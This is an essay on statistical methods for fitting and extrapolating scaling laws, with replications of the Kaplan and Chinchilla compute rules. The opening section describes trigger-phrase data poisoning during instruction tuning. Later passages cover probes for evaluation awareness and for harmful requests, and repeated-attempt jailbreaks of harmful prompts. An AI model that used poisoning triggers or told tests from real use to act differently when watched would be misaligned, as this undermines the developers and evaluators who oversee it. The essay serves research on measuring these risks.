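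### A poisoning trend from one series

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) made an early claim that larger models are easier to poison, based on a single model series. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Tk-Instruct, a series built on Google's T5, with between 770 million and 11 billion parameters. They inserted 100 mislabelled examples to make the models treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified negative texts that mentioned Bond more than twice as often as the smallest model did. The 3-billion model was already wrong nearly every time, so the 11-billion model had almost no room to do worse. The researchers called the trend alarming and suggested that poisoning would become a larger vulnerability over time.

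The paper's other attack, meant to ruin the answers to any task that mentioned the trigger phrase, showed the opposite trend. Average scores fell by 36.9 points in the smallest model and 25.0 points in the largest. The abstract describes both attacks but says only that larger models are more vulnerable.

Wan and colleagues gave no confidence intervals for either comparison of sizes, but they did report variation between training runs. When they spread the poison for the second attack over 18 tasks, the fall in scores ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points between runs, a much larger spread than the 12-point difference between the smallest and largest models. With 36 tasks the range was only 42.9 to 46.0 points, so the noise depends heavily on the setup. The doubling in the James Bond attack is more likely to be real, and differences between developers cannot explain it because the models all come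 from a single series. But nobody can estimate from one family how much the slope varies between families, so the results gave no basis for a forecast about models in general.

### Studies that report each family's trend

Some recent papers make it easier to judge how far a trend extends. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), for example, plots the size trend for each model family separately and gives confidence intervals. It measures how much a system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model, alters the model's internal processing. This is not a risk in itself, but developers often put safety rules in system prompts. In Qwen 2.5, which has six sizes, the measure levels off at 18.8%, 19.4% and 20.1% for the three largest models, and their intervals overlap. In the Llama models, it rises from 35.7% at 3 billion parameters to 64.2% at 70 billion. The middle point of the Llama trend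 is Nemotron-Nano, a version that NVIDIA trained further, so part of the rise could reflect a difference in training.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, studied 20 models from five families. They trained probes to detect false statements, among other things, and measured each probe's error as 1 minus its AUROC. For the seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the error fell as a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.22 and a standard error of 0.02, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.17 to 0.27. They also fitted each of the other families separately.

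| Family | Number of sizes | Error after each doubling of size | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | × 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | × 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | × 0.86 | 0.22 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | × 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | × 0.93 | 0.10 |

Treating the five exponents as the data, as with the invented families, gives an average of 0.25 and an interval from 0.10 to 0.40. This is fairly good evidence that probes for false statements work better on larger models. However, the interval for the exponent of one new family runs from −0.12 to 0.61. The narrow interval for Qwen2.5 applies only to that family, and the other four exponents lie outside it or at its edge.

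Wu and Wei say that the power law holds in every family, but OLMo-3 cannot test this because it has only two sizes, and a line passes exactly through any two points. Their forecasts are stronger evidence because each one uses the smaller models of one family to predict the error of its next size. In Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, the only families with enough sizes for this test, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error.

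## Choosing the curve

After settling on the scores and the models, the analyst has to pick an equation. Equations that give similar values for the tested models can give very different forecasts for larger ones, and the analyst often cannot tell from the data which is right.

### Five common curves

In this table, x is model size and y is the measured property. The other letters are constants that the analyst estimates.

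| Curve | Formula | What it implies beyond the data |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | y = a·x^b | Each tenfold increase in size multiplies y by the same factor, without limit |
| Power law with a floor | y = c + a·x^(−b) | y falls ever more slowly towards c |
| Straight line in log size | y = m + n·log x | Each tenfold increase adds the same amount, without limit |
| Logistic | y = L / (1 + e^(−k(log x − s))) | y rises in an S-shape and levels off at L |
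| Broken power law, one break | y = c + a·x^(−b)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−g·f) | Near size d, the exponent changes from −b to −(b + g) |

A floor makes sense for training loss, because even a perfect model could not predict every word. In the broken power law, f sets how gradual the change is. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) borrowed this curve from astrophysics in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. They point out that a power law cannot change direction, with or without a floor, so it cannot describe a U-shaped trend like those on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. The broken power law can, but every further break adds three constants. With enough breaks it can follow any smooth curve, so a close fit is then little evidence that the curve is right.

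### A score with a ceiling

Suppose a probe for evaluation awareness has a distance from chance of 0.2 on a model with 7 billion parameters, and this distance grows as a power law with exponent 0.2:

y = 0.2·(x/7)^0.2

To reach the ceiling of 0.5, the score must grow by a factor of 2.5, so size must grow by a factor of 2.5^5, or about 98, to around 680 billion parameters. At 1,000 billion, the equation gives a score of 0.54, which would mean an impossible AUROC of 1.04.

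Suppose an analyst has tested five models, with 1, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and their scores lie exactly on this power law. The table shows how closely other curves fit the same five scores, and what each curve predicts. Two of the curves describe the error, 1 − AUROC, which here equals 0.5 − y.

| Curve | Largest miss on the five models | Forecast at 1,000 billion | Forecast at 10,000 billion |
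|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Straight line in log size | 0.006 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Power law for the error | 0.011 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Power law for the error, with a floor of 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Power law whose exponent drops to 0.05 at 50 billion | 0 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

An AUROC measured on 200 prompts of each kind has a standard error of about 0.026, larger than any miss in the table. Scores with this much error would not rule out any of these curves, even though one of them generated the data. The analyst would need about 20 times as many prompts per model to separate the straight line from the power law by two standard errors across the five models combined. More prompts would not reduce the scatter between models, which this example leaves out.

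Fitting the error with a power law, as Wu and Wei did for their safety probes, avoids impossible forecasts because the curve never reaches zero. A logistic with a fixed ceiling avoids them too, but both methods assume that a large enough model would separate tests from ordinary prompts almost perfectly. If some ordinary prompts look exactly like tests, the error has a floor above zero, and scores from small models contain almost no information about how high that floor is.

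### Straight lines on log-log plots

Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range, and logarithmic axes make the range look shorter. A straight log-log plot is therefore weak evidence for a power law unless the sizes span several orders of magnitude. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) plotted three samples of 100 random numbers, drawn from a power-law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution. All three looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. They concluded that a straight plot is necessary for a power law but not sufficient.

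One proposed test of a power law has two parts. The analyst first fits the power law, generates thousands of artificial data sets from it, and counts how many deviate from their own best-fitting power law by more than the real data deviate from theirs. If 10% or fewer do, the analyst rejects the power law. A power law that is not rejected is only plausible, so the analyst then compares it with rival curves using a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are under one curve than under the other. In trials on samples from three distributions, the first part did not, on average, reject the power law for any of them when samples had 100 or fewer data points.

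Clauset and his co-authors were writing about probability distributions, such as how often cities of each size occur, whereas a risk trend is a regression of one quantity on another. Their well-known warning against least squares on log-log plots therefore does not carry over directly. An analyst can still use the logic of their test by simulating scores from the fitted curve with realistic noise, checking whether the real scores deviate more than the simulated ones, and then trying rival curves. The comparison may be inconclusive. In the test that *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) applied to networks, a likelihood ratio too close to zero means that the data cannot distinguish the two candidates.

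Short ranges cause the same problem in practice. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) compared four curves on 213 short runs of toy systems that discover equations. By one common criterion, a stretched exponential fit best in 49% of the runs, a straight line in 22%, a power law in 16% and a log-normal curve in 13%. In all five runs of at least 200 training rounds, a power law that levels off fit best. The short runs ended before the levelling off began, so they could not have revealed it, and a fit that allowed for it reproduced an ordinary power law.

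To test how wide a range of model sizes a fit needs, Wu and Wei refitted their power law for false statements to every set of consecutive sizes in Qwen2.5, a family with seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Fits to two consecutive sizes gave exponents for the fall in error from −0.08 to 0.57. Fits to four sizes, which spanned a factor of 10 to 15 in parameter count, gave exponents from 0.17 to 0.25, close to the 0.22 for all seven. Many families in evaluation-awareness studies have only two sizes.

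### A power law with a known cause

A power law is more credible if there is a reason to expect one. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found such a reason for repeated attempts. Earlier studies had given models many tries at each mathematics problem, or attackers many tries at each harmful prompt, and counted a success if any try worked. The average success rate S after k attempts followed

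−log S ≈ a·k^(−b)

When S is close to 1, the left side is almost equal to the failure rate, so failures fell as a power law. This is puzzling at first, because a model that solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. With p = 0.5, the chance of failing ten attempts in a row is about one in a thousand.

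Averaging over problems changes the shape of the curve. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 0.09 after 10 attempts and 0.01 after 100. This is close to a power law with exponent 1. The model solves the easy problems quickly, so the remaining failures come from harder and harder ones. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). They also proved the converse under mild conditions.

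They checked this on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. The failure rate on each one fell exponentially with repeated attempts, while the average failure rate for most models followed a power law. The exception was the chat-tuned Llama 3 8B, whose average failure rate fell faster than any power law. Attackers broke through on every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no very hard prompts to slow the fall in the average.

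Knowing the cause also helps show where the power law must end. Any real test has a finite number of prompts, and once attackers have made enough attempts to break even the hardest one, their failure rate will fall exponentially. A developer who extended the power law past that point would underestimate how often a persistent attacker succeeds. Trends in model size rarely come with such an explanation, so the case for extending them has to come from the data.

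### Penalties and held-out models

A curve with more constants will usually fit better, whether or not it is right. Information criteria correct for this by adding a penalty for each constant. With least squares, the Akaike criterion (AIC) is

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

where n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of constants, including the variance of the noise. The curve with the lower value wins. The Bayesian criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k·ln n, and a small-sample version of the AIC (AICc) adds a further 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1).

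Adding a floor to a power law raises k from 3 to 4. With ten models, the longer equation is preferred only if it reduces the squared error by at least 18% under the AIC, 21% under the BIC or 45% under the AICc. A broken power law with a floor and one break has k = 7, and under the AICc it must cut the squared error to 1/400 of the power law's. Ten models are therefore nearly always too few to support a break. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) used the AICc to choose among four curves separately for each model it studied.

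These criteria assume independent errors, but errors for models from the same family are correlated. They also require the analyst to measure every curve's errors on the same scale, either the score or its logarithm.

A penalty also does not account for how many equations the analyst tried. *Predictable Scale* (2025) chose a formula for training loss by searching over combinations of simple transformations, with three options in each of four places (81 possible combinations). Two power laws gave a fitting error of 0.132, replacing one of them with a stretched exponential reduced it to 0.115, and replacing both gave the lowest error. The best of many candidates will fit somewhat better by luck, so a formula chosen this way needs to be tested on data not used in the search.

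In cross-validation, the analyst fits each candidate curve to part of the data and compares its predictions with the rest. Removing one model at a time mostly tests how well a curve interpolates between known sizes, and other models from the same family remain in the fit. It is better to remove a whole family when forecasting new families, and to remove the largest models when forecasting larger ones.

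This works only if the held-out models are much larger than the rest. In the example with the ceiling, a straight line in log size fitted to the four smaller models predicts a score of 0.256 for the model with 32 billion parameters. The true score is 0.271, and the difference is within measurement error. At 1,000 billion parameters the two curves would differ by about 0.14, so testing one model would be enough to tell them apart if a model that large were available.

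Caballero and colleagues compared how well five curves predicted results at larger scales. The broken power law predicted best on 69% of 72 image-recognition tests and 75% of 20 language tests, while the next best curve did so on 14% and 10%. But its error was more than twice that of a plain power law on one image test, and about seven times that of the best other curve on a unit-conversion test. It also could not predict a distant break. In four-digit addition, the curve bent at about 415 training examples, but the researchers could predict the rest accurately only when the fit included results from at least 720.

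*RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of models that predict what a robot will see, fitted its candidate curves to 47 checkpoints with up to 2 billion parameters and scored them on 33 checkpoints with 4 billion or 8 billion. The design is sound, but the 33 checkpoints come from only two sizes, so they provide far fewer than 33 independent tests. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that extrapolation remains uncertain even with flexible curves that usually predict well, and proposes a Bayesian method in place of a single best fit.

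### Six functions for the same probes

Wu and Wei's study is a good example of testing the form of a curve openly. Besides model size, they varied the number of labelled examples used to train each probe, D, from 32 to a million. A probe's error starts at 0.5, the error rate from guessing, and falls towards the lowest error possible for a model of that size. They tried six functions for the share of this drop achieved after D labels, and published the results for all six.

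| Function | Constants per model | Typical miss for false statements, Qwen2.5 | Median miss over ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill, D/(D + D₀) | 1 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Exponential, 1 − e^(−D/D₀) | 1 | 0.028 | 0.030 |
| Hyperbolic tangent, tanh(D/D₀) | 1 | 0.032 | 0.034 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 0.065 | 0.068 |
| Hill with exponent, D^g/(D^g + D₀^g) | 2 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Weibull, 1 − e^(−(D/D₀)^g) | 2 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

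The Hill function with an exponent, which is a logistic curve in log D, fitted best, but Wu and Wei chose the plain Hill function for their main type of probe because it has one fewer constant. The plain version had the lowest error among the one-constant functions in nine of the ten settings. The table shows how much accuracy this simplification loses, and in two settings the loss is large. Letting the exponent vary reduces the typical error from 0.040 to 0.012 for detecting harmful requests, and from 0.045 to 0.015 for harmful requests hidden in documents, even when all model sizes share one exponent.

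These six functions describe the effect of more labels, so they do not test the power law in model size. To test that, Wu and Wei fitted curves to the three smallest Qwen2.5 models and predicted the error at 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. The power law came within 0.02 of the measured error in 68% of 22 predictions, compared with 23% for assuming no improvement beyond the 3-billion-parameter model and 14% for a straight line in log size. The power law was clearly more accurate than both, even when extrapolated to more than 20 times the largest size in the fit, but the test covered only one model family.

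They also looked for a floor in the error as model size and the number of labels increase together. The best estimate of this floor was zero on five of the six tasks. If the equations are right, this rules out a substantial floor within the tested range, but the error could still level off in models larger than 72 billion parameters.

### When one equation fits in many ways

Choosing the equation does not always settle the forecast. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, studied the usual equation for training loss, which comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study:

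L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

Here N is the number of parameters, D is now the number of training tokens and E is the floor. A straight line has a single least-squares solution that a formula gives directly, but this equation does not. Analysts therefore start from a grid of guesses for the five constants, improve each guess in small steps until no small change helps, and keep the best result. This procedure doesn't show whether a better fit exists, or whether very different constants would fit just as well.

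Mlodozeniec and Frei applied it to four real data sets: 149 training runs from Apple researchers, 81 from an open project called Delphi, 123 from the Chinchilla study and 133 from Meta's Llama 3. They used 3,125 starting guesses, close to the original Chinchilla practice. Then they searched for other constants that fitted the data at least as well, and picked the ones that gave the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest training compute in the data. The range between the two resulting curves is a prediction envelope.

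The two curves imply very different amounts of compute for the same target loss. The larger amount was 14 times the smaller in the data set with the narrowest envelope and 146 times in the one with the widest. The gap can be this large because loss falls slowly as compute increases. If each doubling of compute reduces loss by 1%, two curves that differ by 5% in loss differ by about five doublings, or a factor of 32, in compute.

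Part of this spread comes from poor optimisation. The fitting loss, which is the total penalty for a fit's errors, was between 2% and 180% above the true minimum in the standard fits. A better fit would exclude some of the alternatives. More starting guesses usually narrowed the envelope, but on the Llama 3 data, 32 guesses produced a better fit than 3,125.

To show that better optimisation is not enough, they built an artificial data set of ten points with 2% noise and fitted a simpler, three-constant power law with a floor. Two fits whose fitting losses differed by less than 0.12% gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by a factor of 74.6, again at 300 times the range of the data. Both fits are near-optimal, meaning that their fitting loss is within a small tolerance of the minimum, here 1%. They designed the data to be ambiguous, so the example shows that such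 disagreement can happen but not how often it does.

Their remedy is an algorithm that searches every combination of constants within stated limits. They first rewrite the constants so that raising any of them can only raise the predicted loss at the tested sizes. In a region defined by a range for each constant, the predictions from the lowest and highest values then bound all the others. If a measured loss lies outside those bounds, every fit in the region must miss it by at least the distance to the nearest bound. The sum of these minimum misses is the lowest fitting loss the region could contain. If that sum is higher than the fitting loss of the best fit so far, the algorithm discards the region. Otherwise, it splits the region in two and repeats the check.

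The search provably ends and returns a fit within a chosen tolerance of the best possible one. A second version returns a range of predictions for a larger model. This range is guaranteed to include the predictions of all near-optimal fits, and is no wider than a slightly larger tolerance would allow. With three constants, each end of the range took less than a minute to compute. The computation required rises steeply with the number of constants, so Mlodozeniec and Frei could not feasibly compute guaranteed ranges for the real data. The ratios of 14 and 146 come from an ordinary search, which may have missed more extreme fits.

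A prediction envelope covers different fits to the same measurements, but not the different measurements that new training runs would have produced, so it is not a confidence interval. A tolerance of 1% is also strict, because for a least-squares fit with ten points and three constants, a 95% confidence interval would include fits with a squared error up to about 80% above the minimum.

The guarantee also holds only for the chosen equation. The artificial data came from a power law that bends once and has no floor. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, that power law gives a loss of 0.045, but the guaranteed envelope runs from 0.120 to 0.239. Every near-optimal fit is therefore too high by a factor of more than 2.6. This happens because the fitted equation has a floor and no bend, so it can match the bend only as the start of levelling off. To guard against this, an analyst would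 have to compute an envelope for each plausible curve.

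## What replications of training-loss scaling laws found

Scaling laws for training loss are a test of whether more models and more control over training remove these problems. Some of these laws rest on hundreds of runs. Two have shaped how developers allocate compute, and other researchers have since found errors in both.

### Two rules for dividing compute

A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. The number of arithmetic operations is roughly

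C = 6·N·D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so a model twice as large can see only half as many tokens. As the budget grows, the best model size grows as a power law, C^a, and the best number of tokens grows as C^(1−a). The two laws disagree about a.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) recommended training very large models on a relatively modest amount of data. It estimated that the optimal model size grows as compute raised to the power 0.88, or 0.73 after adjusting for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) estimated an exponent of about 0.50 from more than 400 trained models. With 100 times the compute, an exponent of 0.73 implies a model 29 times as large and 3.5 times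 as much data, while an exponent of 0.50 implies 10 times as much of each.

To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on four times as much data. It beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, though *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the ratio is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run often train a small one on far more text.

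### Where the two exponents came from

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the setup one step at a time. The study included more than 900 training runs, with models of 16 sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table shows the results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text. Each row keeps the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row drops the learning-rate decay.

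| Setup | Exponent a | 95% interval | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.82 to 0.85 | 0.999 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.706 | 0.69 to 0.72 | 0.998 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.59 to 0.62 | 0.993 |
| Add learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.56 to 0.59 | 0.998 |
| Tune the training settings for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.49 to 0.50 | 0.997 |

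The last layer turns a model's activations into a prediction of the next token. Leaving it out of the count understates compute by about 10% for the larger models but by about 90% for the smallest, which changes the slope of the fitted line. Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate (the size of each update) gradually rises. Kaplan's team used the same long warmup at every model size. Small models had to train on extra text to finish it, so the best amount of data looked too high at small budgets and seemed to grow too slowly as budgets increased.

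Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different cause, that Kaplan's team had not matched the learning-rate decay to the length of each run. Correcting this lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final setup reached 0.50 without any decay. On a second data set, the exponent fell in a similar sequence from 0.864 to 0.518.

R-squared was at least 0.993 at every step, and the intervals around the wrong exponents were narrow and excluded 0.50. The errors changed smoothly with model size, so they altered the slope without scattering the points, and an analyst who saw only the first fit would have had no reason to doubt it.

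Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached an overlapping explanation mostly by algebra. Kaplan's team had left out embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the numbers a model works with. For models built like Chinchilla, Pearce and Song estimated that

total parameters = N + 47,491·N^(1/3)

where N here excludes embeddings. By this formula, embeddings account for 83% of the total when N is 1 million, about half when it is 10 million and under 5% when it is 1 billion. Pearce and Song then took the Chinchilla equation as true, generated artificial training curves over Kaplan's range of sizes, and counted parameters as Kaplan's team had. The exponent came out at 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published coefficients they used. Counted this way, the relation is not a power law at all, but it resembles one over that range.

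Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted embedding parameters and 0.74 when they did not. Five models this small would be weak evidence alone, but Porian and colleagues found a similar effect in far larger experiments. Porian and colleagues also note that Pearce and Song's analysis explains Kaplan's adjusted exponent of 0.73 but not the original 0.88, because they overlooked the warmup problem.

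### An interval that needed 600,000 runs

The Chinchilla law had a separate problem. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent by three methods, and two of them supported about 20 tokens per parameter. The remaining method fitted the equation from the previous section, L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β), to all the runs at once. Minimizing L for a fixed budget gives

a = β/(α + β)

and for this they reported a confidence interval from 0.454 to 0.455.

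In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate that fit. They had no table of results, so they recovered 245 runs from a figure in the original paper. The figure was a vector graphic, which records the coordinates and colour of every point. The coordinates gave each model's size and compute, and the colour gave its loss to within about 0.01.

Five outlier runs had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and some of them had losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain such high losses. They left the five runs out of their main fit and reported the fit with all 245 runs in an appendix. The table compares the results, with standard errors in brackets.

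| | Published fit | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |
| a, as reported | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) | 0.512 (0.03) |
| a, calculated from α and β | 0.456 | 0.513 | 0.567 |
| Best tokens per parameter, as reported | about 70 | about 20 | 25.6 |

The published fit implied an optimal ratio of 70 tokens per parameter, which was inconsistent with the other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Refitting to 240 runs removed the inconsistency.

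Besiroglu and colleagues compared the published interval with their own. Their standard error of 0.018 gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times the published width. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, matching the published interval would take 50² = 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000, while Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500.

A lead author on the Chinchilla paper then confirmed that the optimiser, the program that searches for the best coefficients, had stopped too early. It stops when its steps no longer bring enough improvement, and the team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. To get the interval, they refitted the equation to random resamples of the runs, and the optimiser stopped too early there as well. Each refit barely moved from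 its starting point, so the resamples gave nearly the same coefficients and the interval came out too narrow.

Most of the visible misfit came from rounding. The paper printed β as 0.28, while comments in its source files give 0.2849. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, that difference inflates the data term by about 13%. Even without rounding, the original coefficients fitted significantly worse than the new ones. Many later studies relied on the published values. According to Epoch AI's summary of the replication, *Chinchilla Scaling*, many of those studies' results may need revision, including some of Epoch's own.

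The appendix reports an exponent of 0.512 with the five dropped runs included, almost the same as the 0.513 without them. But the α and β printed beside the 0.512 imply an exponent of 0.567, and about 6 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget rather than 25.6. An independent refit supports the higher exponent. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, fitted the same equation to 217 of the recovered runs and got exponents from 0.557 to 0.567, with α and β close to those in the appendix.

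Dropping 2% of the runs therefore seems to move the exponent by about 0.05, three times the standard error of the main estimate. The exclusion is defensible, since nobody would train a useful model on so little text, and the criticism of the published fit holds with or without those runs. But the refitted exponent is less certain than a standard error of 0.02 suggests.

### The narrow interval reproduced

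Reading losses from colours adds noise, which could have widened the replication's interval. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, avoided this problem by using a different figure from the Chinchilla paper, which plots loss on a numbered axis, so they could read it from each point's position. They recovered 115 runs automatically, refitted the equation, and got an exponent of about 0.50 with an interval about 0.045 wide. This interval is more than 40 times as wide as the published one and close in width to the one Besiroglu and colleagues found.

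Sun and Xiao also reproduced the narrow interval. The interval was wide when they fitted each resample independently, but narrow when they used what they call a common shortcut, starting each fit from the coefficients of the earlier one. If an optimiser starts at an earlier answer and hardly moves, the spread across resamples reflects how little it moved rather than the uncertainty in the data. This result does not establish what the original team did, but it is consistent with the cause that team confirmed.

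### Refits that change one choice at a time

Few scaling papers give readers enough detail to find such an error. Of the 51 that Li and colleagues surveyed, many did not describe their curve fitting or share their analysis code, and only 17 provided scores or model checkpoints. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or compute, a choice that accounts for much of the gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla results. Papers that stated their number of data points usually had far fewer than the 240 from which Besiroglu and colleagues obtained a standard error of 0.018.

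Li and colleagues also refitted the Chinchilla equation to the 245 runs recovered by Besiroglu's team, the runs from Porian's team, and runs of their own models, which had 12 million to 1 billion parameters. In one test they varied only the optimiser's starting point. On the recovered Chinchilla runs, starting from the published coefficients gave nearly the published result, but a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. A replicator who reasonably started from the published values would therefore have confirmed them. On Li and colleagues' own models, the full search usually gave the law that differed most from Chinchilla's.

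Another test varied the learning rate. The best rate was 0.004 for the smallest models and 0.001 for the largest. Using a single rate for every size greatly changed the fitted law compared with using the best rate for each. The fitting error was lowest when every model used 0.001, even though the smaller models would have trained better at other rates.

They also tried forcing α and β to be equal, as some earlier work had done. With this constraint, the fits to all three sets of runs came close to the published Chinchilla law, compared with only one without it. But setting α equal to β makes a exactly 0.5 whatever the data, so the agreement is not evidence for equal scaling.

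The equation Kaplan's team used was even harder to fit. In Li's refits, the recommended amount of training data kept coming out as a single unit. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) offers a possible reason. In 183 of its 900 fits of that equation, the optimiser adjusted only the exponents and left the other two of the four coefficients at their starting values. Even an optimiser that works properly cannot resolve the ambiguity that Mlodozeniec and Frei found between equally good fits.

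### A bias that remains without noise

One of the two Chinchilla methods that supported 20 tokens per parameter also has a weakness. The analyst trains models of different sizes at each of several compute budgets. For each budget, the analyst fits a parabola to loss against the logarithm of model size and takes its lowest point as the best size. Fitting a power law to these best sizes against compute then gives the exponent. Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and others have used this method, partly because it needs no difficult optimisation.

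Czech and colleagues tested the parabola fit on noise-free data generated from the Chinchilla equation. A parabola is symmetric, but the true loss curve is not unless α equals β, so the parabola's lowest point is off. If the tested sizes are centred on the true best size, the error is the same at every budget, and the fit gets the exponent right but predicts too little data. The prediction was 0.3% too low when the sizes ran from half to twice the best one, and 5.1% too low when they ran from a sixteenth to 16 times. With α three times as large as β, the errors for the same two ranges were 1.7% and 23%. If the tested sizes also drift off centre as the budget grows, the exponent is wrong too.

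They then recovered the runs behind Meta's scaling law for Llama 3 from a published figure. At the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, the parabola method put the optimal number of training tokens about 60% higher than a direct fit of the equation did. Under the direct fit, training on that many tokens would waste 6.5% of the compute, or $1.4 million (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million). This estimate comes from comparing the two methods and assumes that the equation is right. Nobody trained both models to measure the loss.

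The two methods gave nearly identical estimates for Llama 3 after Czech and colleagues removed points far from the centre of each parabola and all points from budgets where the curve was too flat to show a clear minimum. On the recovered Chinchilla runs, the same filters reduced the disputed share of the budget from 37.9% to 12.5% but did not eliminate it. Besiroglu and colleagues had counted agreement with the other Chinchilla methods as further evidence for their refit. That argument is weaker if one of those methods is biased and the agreement depends on which runs the analyst keeps.

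### What survived

The Chinchilla paper's main recommendation, to increase model size and data at roughly the same rate, has held up well. The corrected and refitted exponents range from 0.49 to 0.57, well below Kaplan's 0.73. These estimates are not all independent, because Besiroglu's team, Sun and Xiao, and Czech's team all used runs from the same paper. But Porian's team trained new models and got 0.50 and 0.52, and Chinchilla itself beat a model four times its size, a result that did not depend on a precise fit.

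Replication did not support the stated precision, and precision matters for long extrapolations. If compute grows 10,000-fold, an exponent of 0.513 lowers the best number of tokens per parameter by a factor of about 1.3, while 0.567 lowers it by a factor of about 3.4. For models trained with 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their fit.

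The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is hard to estimate because loss changes little near it. According to the refit to 240 runs, training a model on Chinchilla's budget with 70 tokens per parameter would raise the loss by only about 0.004, equivalent to wasting about 15% of the compute. A developer can therefore follow a poorly estimated rule and still get a good model, which may be why the errors in the published fit went unnoticed for two years.

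### What carries over to risk trends

A high R-squared and a narrow interval don't rule out an error that grows or shrinks with model size. In Kaplan's case, the error came from how compute was counted and from warmup. In a risk trend, it could come from a scorer that misgrades larger models more often, and the points would fit the wrong line just as closely.

The definition of model size also matters. Whether to count embeddings is a minor issue for models with billions of parameters, but mixture-of-experts models are a bigger concern because they use only some of their parameters for each token. An analyst can plot such a model by its total parameters or by the number it uses per token, and the two can differ several-fold. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models on the original evaluation-awareness curve, is a mixture-of-experts model.

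Unlike ordinary log-log regression, fitting a logistic curve, a power law with a floor or a mixed model requires an optimiser, so the early-stopping error can occur. Analysts who use these models should start the optimiser from many points, fit every resample from scratch and check that the coefficients change.

Readers can also check whether there are enough data points to support the stated precision, the same check that revealed the problem with the Chinchilla interval. With 15 runs instead of 240, and the same noise and range of sizes, the standard error of 0.018 would have been about 0.07. Evaluation scores are also far noisier than training loss. One team trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model five times on different random subsets of its data, and the losses had a standard deviation of only 0.1%. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 on 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error is about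 10% of the gap between its score and chance.

The methods that settled the dispute are harder to apply to risky capabilities. Porian's team could change one training setting at a time, but researchers who study released models cannot retrain Gemma on Llama's data to see whether its awareness scores change. Hoffmann's team could test their rule by training the model it recommended, but someone forecasting a risk in larger models usually has to wait until a developer builds one.

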